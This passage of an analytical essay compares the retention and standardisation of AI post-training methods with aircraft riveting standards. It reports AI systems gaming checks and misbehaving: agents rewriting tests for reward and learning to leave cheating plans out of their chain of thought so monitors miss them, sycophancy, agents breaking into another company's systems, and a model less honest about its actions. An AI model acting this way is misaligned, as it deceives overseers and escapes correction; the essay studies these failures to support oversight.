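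In a follow-up, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's later work on summarising forum posts. They listed more than twenty details that mattered. One was to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, which makes both the KL estimate and PPO's measure of how much the model has changed unreliable.

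Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained with the rebuilt method, wrote better summaries than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. This shows that the method works, but because the new models were larger and came from a different family, it doesn't show that the method matches the original in every respect.

OpenAI's code preserved nearly all these settings but did not show which ones affected the results. Huang and colleagues found out by running the old program, which will become harder as the last suitable machines disappear. Several of the details they recovered have also become less useful because they concern a value model, which predicts the reward while a reply is still being written, and GRPO works without one.

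### Recent losses and apparent losses

Data and software still go missing, though often only in part. In January 2025, Hugging Face disabled a widely used copy of MATH, the collection of problems that MATH-500 comes from, after a copyright complaint. Other copies stayed online, so researchers could still get the problems, though less conveniently.

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, nobody outside the company has a copy to use after the company withdraws it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 Preview from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. A team that had used it to grade replies would still have the grading prompt but could no longer reproduce the grades.

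When researchers can't repeat a result, it doesn't necessarily mean that a working method has been forgotten. The Open-RS gains that disappeared on retesting were probably mostly noise, and Jose and Stastny tried inoculation prompting on a different model and different tasks from Anthropic's.

It is hard to find well-documented cases of a company losing a post-training method because its staff left. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, since a company would have little reason to announce one and might not know it had happened.

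### Why lasting loss may be unlikely

There are good reasons to doubt that post-training could be uninvented, even partly. Computers can copy code, settings and logs exactly, and a saved model keeps behaving as it did. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models, with few exceptions, for as long as the company exists. Many companies also post-train models all the time, so the field has had no break of the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined.

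Rivals can also quickly find methods that work equally well. The *DAPO* team did so within weeks of DeepSeek's paper, and the Claude agents within days on Qwen's base model.

This argument is persuasive for methods that raise scores on mathematics or code. A laboratory that forgets such a method will see its scores fall, and it can try alternatives until the scores recover. It may never learn what the old method was, but it doesn't need to if the new one works as well. The NNSA tried to do the same thing with its alternative to Fogbank.

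Saved weights are less helpful when a laboratory moves to a new base model. The old model still refuses the right requests, for example, but its weights don't show which part of the training taught it to. The laboratory could distil the old model, but that would copy its mistakes too.

### Practices that few people would rediscover

Rediscovery depends on how many people are looking and how easily they can tell when they have succeeded. Suppose a coding method is lost and ten laboratories are looking for something like it, each with an independent 30 percent chance of finding it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. If only two laboratories are looking for a lost safety practice, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that either finds it is 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but a safety practice that brings in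 no customers could easily be less likely to be rediscovered than a coding method.

Each company that releases a powerful model also has to retain or rediscover safety practices itself. If it forgets how to stop a model from deceiving people, its users remain at risk even if every rival still knows how. Forgetting how to make a model better at coding is different because customers can go to a rival.

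Such a practice could be lost by accident. An engineer who finds an inoculation prompt in old training data sees an instruction telling the model that cheating is acceptable. If she doesn't know why it is there, deleting it looks like an obvious improvement. The model might do just as well on coding tests afterwards, and the wider misalignment might show up only in tests that nobody thinks to run.

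Something similar may already have happened with the 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI believes its changes weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. As with the purer Fogbank, each change had looked like an improvement, and the developers had not realised how much depended on what they were weakening. But they still had the previous version and restored it within days, which strongly supports the view that losses don't last.

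Some safety practices do get rediscovered. Two groups described inoculation prompting in the same month, Anthropic's agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on, and many academics study these problems without a commercial reason to. But where no test exists, or failures are too rare to measure, a new team is more like a weapons designer after a test ban, who can read documents but has few chances to test their judgment.

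A laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping a way to reproduce the original failure, along with a description of the practice that prevents it. For an inoculation prompt, it would keep a few of the tasks that a model can cheat on and the tests that revealed the misalignment. An engineer who wants to delete the odd instruction could then train a small model without it and see whether the misalignment returns.

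## Whether post-training can settle on standards

A laboratory that can reproduce an old failure protects its own knowledge. An industry can go further and agree on standards for everyone, as American aircraft makers eventually did with flush rivets. That suggests an argument about post-training:

1. Flush riveting moved from shop rules to shared standards.
2. It did so because of identifiable conditions. Military buyers could impose a standard, a public laboratory tested the makers' samples, materials were stable, engineers had agreed measures of a good joint, and the war pushed companies to share.
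3. Post-training meets these conditions, or could.
4. Therefore developers can standardise the lore of post-training too.

The first premise is true of only part of the craft. A mechanic who needs an MS20426-AD4-6 rivet can look up a specification that fixes its material, head type, diameter and length. Aircraft makers and rivet makers use the same specification (Aircraft Systems Tech, 2024). The 4 means a diameter of 4/32 inch and the 6 a length of 6/16 inch, but the part number doesn't specify how hard to press on the rivet gun.

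Standards also differ in what they cover. A recipe standard fixes how to do the work, such as cutting every recess at 100°. A test standard fixes how to measure the result, whatever the method, and a record standard fixes what to write down and keep. In riveting, the test standard came before the recipe standard. The five makers whose joints Brueggeman compared in 1942 had not agreed on a head angle, but the National Bureau of Standards was already on its second series of standard test specimens.

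The second premise is hard to prove from a single case. All five conditions held to some degree, but the records don't show which ones mattered. For instance, some sharing didn't need a war, since Berlin gave other companies his findings on tools and production through an engineering society in 1939.

### Who could impose a standard, and who could test?

The Army and Navy had standards for aircraft materials before anyone standardized the rivet head. The Bureau checked the manufacturers' rivets and sheet against Army or Navy specifications before relying on the results. A company that wanted military orders had a strong reason to meet those specifications.

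No customer has that kind of power over post-training. The blogger thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* describes the accord of September 2026, which commits AI companies to internal controls and to internal and external review but is voluntary. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said publicly that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could write good standards, but its founders would be writing rules for themselves. The European Union comes closest to the military buyer because it can make compliance a condition of selling in its market.

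The Bureau planned to run the same tests on samples from 15 manufacturers. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developer. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. These organisations can see checkpoints and training data that no public benchmark reveals. But because they are studying different questions at one company, their work can't show whether its models are safer than a rival's. The Bureau's programme was designed to allow that kind of comparison between joints.

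However, outside testing by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Laboratories now face some pressure to share their post-training methods, though it is weaker than the pressure on aircraft makers in wartime. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October. A company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, so it has a reason to want rules that also apply to them. But a better post-training method at a rival laboratory mostly helps the rival, whereas in 1942 a better joint at a rival's factory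 still helped the customer both companies were supplying.

### A material that keeps changing

The makers in the 1942 tests used a few standard aluminium alloys. A shop that learned to dimple one sheet of 24S-T alloy could expect the next sheet to behave much the same. Post-training teams often get a new base model before they have finished learning about the old one, and a β or learning rate chosen for the old model may not suit the new one.

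Even keeping the base model doesn't guarantee a similar result. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, because the new model was less honest about what it had done and more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi reports that OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it apparently thought different training could produce an acceptable model. A recipe standard would have to specify which differences in training matter, and developers don't yet know enough to write one.

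This condition is therefore the hardest for post-training to meet. Developers could make it easier to meet by agreeing to test recipes on a few fixed open base models, but they would learn less about current models as the fixed ones aged.

### Formats, documents and safety cases

The most widely shared convention in post-training is probably the message format. Programmers commonly supply a conversation as a list of messages with roles, and software applies the model's own template, so an application can switch models without rewriting every conversation. Rivets and countersinking tools from different suppliers had to fit together for the same reason. Two companies' data mixtures never have to fit together, so companies have little commercial reason to standardise them.

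The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of training and testing, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, and to give it to regulators on request. Most published recipes leave out these reasons. But a developer might still write only that it wanted "breadth and quality", and the requirement will be of little use if regulators accept that.

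OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relates the company's practices to the EU's rules, California's frontier AI law and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under the EU rules to reassess the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. A post-training run can therefore require a revised safety report even if the base model is unchanged.

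Companies had begun to converge on some safety documents before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published safety policies, the first from September 2023. A central element of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Companies that adopt the same threshold can still train their models in entirely different ways.

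A safety case goes further than a policy. The UK AI Safety Institute defined it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and Anthropic adopted that definition in 2024. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

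Under OpenAI's guidelines, the training team argues that it has reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour, that the model can't escape its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and that monitors would catch it if it misbehaved. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes these steps and adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. The dissent report is a sensible precaution against a team persuading itself, though a dissenter who works for the same company may not feel free to be harsh.

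The guidelines also set rules for records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading replies, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Suppose a laboratory discovers in March that a model it had used as a grader since January was rewarding flattery. A complete record would let it find the models that learned from those grades, so it wouldn't have to suspect every model it trained in those months.

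*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that safety cases for alignment fall short of established practice in safety assurance. OpenAI calls these safety cases an aspiration and says they are harder to write than those for aviation or nuclear power because each level of capability brings new complexity. A training team arguing that a model won't deceive its users has nothing as dependable to cite as the table of tested strengths an engineer can use to argue that a riveted joint will hold.

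By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Transluce will see some of the safety-case documents. But thezvi objects that none of the four outside assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so outsiders must still rely mainly on the company's own account.

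### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

One of OpenAI's guidelines is specific enough to be a recipe standard: during reinforcement learning, automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

A plan to cheat often shows up in a model's chain of thought, but penalizing the plan there can teach the model to hide it. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing a set of tests. Honest attempts succeed 40 percent of the time, so they earn 0.4 on average, while rewriting the tests always earns 1. The team adds a grader that reads the agent's reasoning and deducts 1 point whenever it finds a plan to rewrite the tests. Open cheating now earns 0, which is less than honest work earns, so the agent may well cheat less at first. But cheating without writing down the plan still earns 1. With enough training, the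 agent can learn to leave out the plan and keep cheating.

The team would then be worse off than if it had never added the penalty, because the agent would still cheat and a monitor reading its reasoning would find nothing wrong.

A grader can still penalise cheating that it detects in the agent's actions or final code. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward only means that the agent does not learn to disguise its reasoning for the grader, so developers can still use it as evidence. The drawback is that penalising bad reasoning might have reduced cheating in a short run.

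The rule may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning honest. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a team could still fine-tune a model on examples chosen because their reasoning looks innocent. The model might then learn to make its own reasoning look innocent.

OpenAI has broken this rule by accident. It discovered that graders could see chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. If the news alone had raised someone's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 1 to 2 percent,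 the evidence would lower it to 1.2 percent. The figure is one person's judgment, but an outside estimate of the remaining concern is useful.

The mistake also shows that writing a rule down isn't enough to ensure compliance. Passing reasoning to a grader, like doubling the start marker in a chat template, may not crash anything. A team could put a distinctive phrase in the reasoning of a test reply and set its software to block training from starting if the phrase reaches a grader. It could also record exactly what each grader received, so that an auditor could check compliance without learning the grading criteria.

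### Agreeing on a measure

Engineers had not fully agreed on how to measure a joint when the Bureau began comparing makers. For some makers, Brueggeman recorded the stresses at which the sheets had slipped by 1, 3 and 5 percent of the rivet's diameter, and for others he used 1, 5 and 10 percent. Lundquist and Gottlieb used 4 percent. The testing programme therefore helped produce agreement on measures, and post-training doesn't necessarily need that agreement in advance.

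Researchers have proposed a measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, a property they call monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, wanted a way to track it because new training methods or data might weaken it. Their score, g-mean², is

g-mean² = (share of bad cases the monitor flags) × (share of good cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 90 percent of bad cases and clears 80 percent of good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the good ones.

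This score, like the choice between yield load and breaking load, reflects a judgment about what matters. A monitor that flags 90 percent of bad cases and clears 60 percent of good ones scores 0.54. A monitor that flags 60 percent and clears 90 percent gets the same score, although it misses four times as many bad cases. A developer watching for an escape attempt would prefer the first monitor, while one whose staff had to read every alarm might prefer the second.

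The tests behind the score are at least available to others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has since proposed shared checks that laboratories would have to pass before building systems beyond agreed limits. The first would be for monitorability, but OpenAI did not specify a passing score. Choosing a number would be more contentious than it was for rivets, because a threshold that blocks one company's next model may let a rival continue.

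### The case against standardising early

Post-training has changed so fast that standardizing recipes early looks risky. A standard based on 2022 practice would probably have required a KL penalty, and by 2025 developers of mathematics models would have needed an exemption.

A recipe standard could also preserve an error. Suppose the industry had adopted the original GRPO loss, whose placement of the KL estimate Tang and Munos later criticised. Every developer who complied would have had the same incorrect gradient, and anyone who corrected it would have broken the standard. When laboratories use different recipes, differences in their results can at least lead someone to look for the cause.

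Secrecy is another obstacle. A company that has spent months finding a good data mixture will not want to give it to competitors, and a rule requiring publication might encourage companies to wait for others to do the work.

These are good objections to most recipe standards, but they are weaker against standards for tests and records. A rule that a laboratory must log what its graders received still makes sense after the laboratory changes its learning algorithm. Tests go out of date, as the Bureau's second series of specimens suggests, but a standards body can revise them. Even the rule about graders may need revising if researchers find a safe way to train on reasoning. Until then, it has a clear rationale, imposes a relatively small burden, and doesn't restrict the rest of the recipe.

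Testing needn't give away a company's methods either. The Bureau sent each company's results to that company and to government agencies as soon as it finished the tests. In a summary for a wider but still restricted readership, each company could use its report number to compare its joints with the others' without learning whose were better.

Replacing developers' names with numbers would hide less today, because there are only a few frontier developers and readers could often guess which was which from the models' scores or writing style. Anonymity would also be a problem for someone deciding whether to use a model, who needs to know if it is the one that failed. Regulators could receive the names while competitors received only the numbers, but the public would still have to rely on the regulators to act.

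OpenAI's agreement with Apollo handles the problem differently. Everyone knows which company Apollo is assessing, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement still makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may be bitter about losing their jobs, but they worked closely on an earlier outside investigation and knew how such access works in practice.

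A public laboratory could run a closer equivalent of the 1942 programme by giving every developer the same base model and computing budget. Each developer would post-train the model using its own data and methods, which it would not have to reveal. The laboratory would then test the finished models for deception, needless refusals and monitorability, and return the results under code numbers.

Developers might use a different recipe on their commercial models, or take unusual care with the test model, as an aircraft maker could have given its specimens to its best riveter. The laboratory would also need to keep some tests secret so that nobody could train on them. If one model were much more deceptive than the others, the laboratory could not tell why from the score alone. Brueggeman couldn't explain maker 2's cracks either, but he could tell the company that none of the other makers had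 them.
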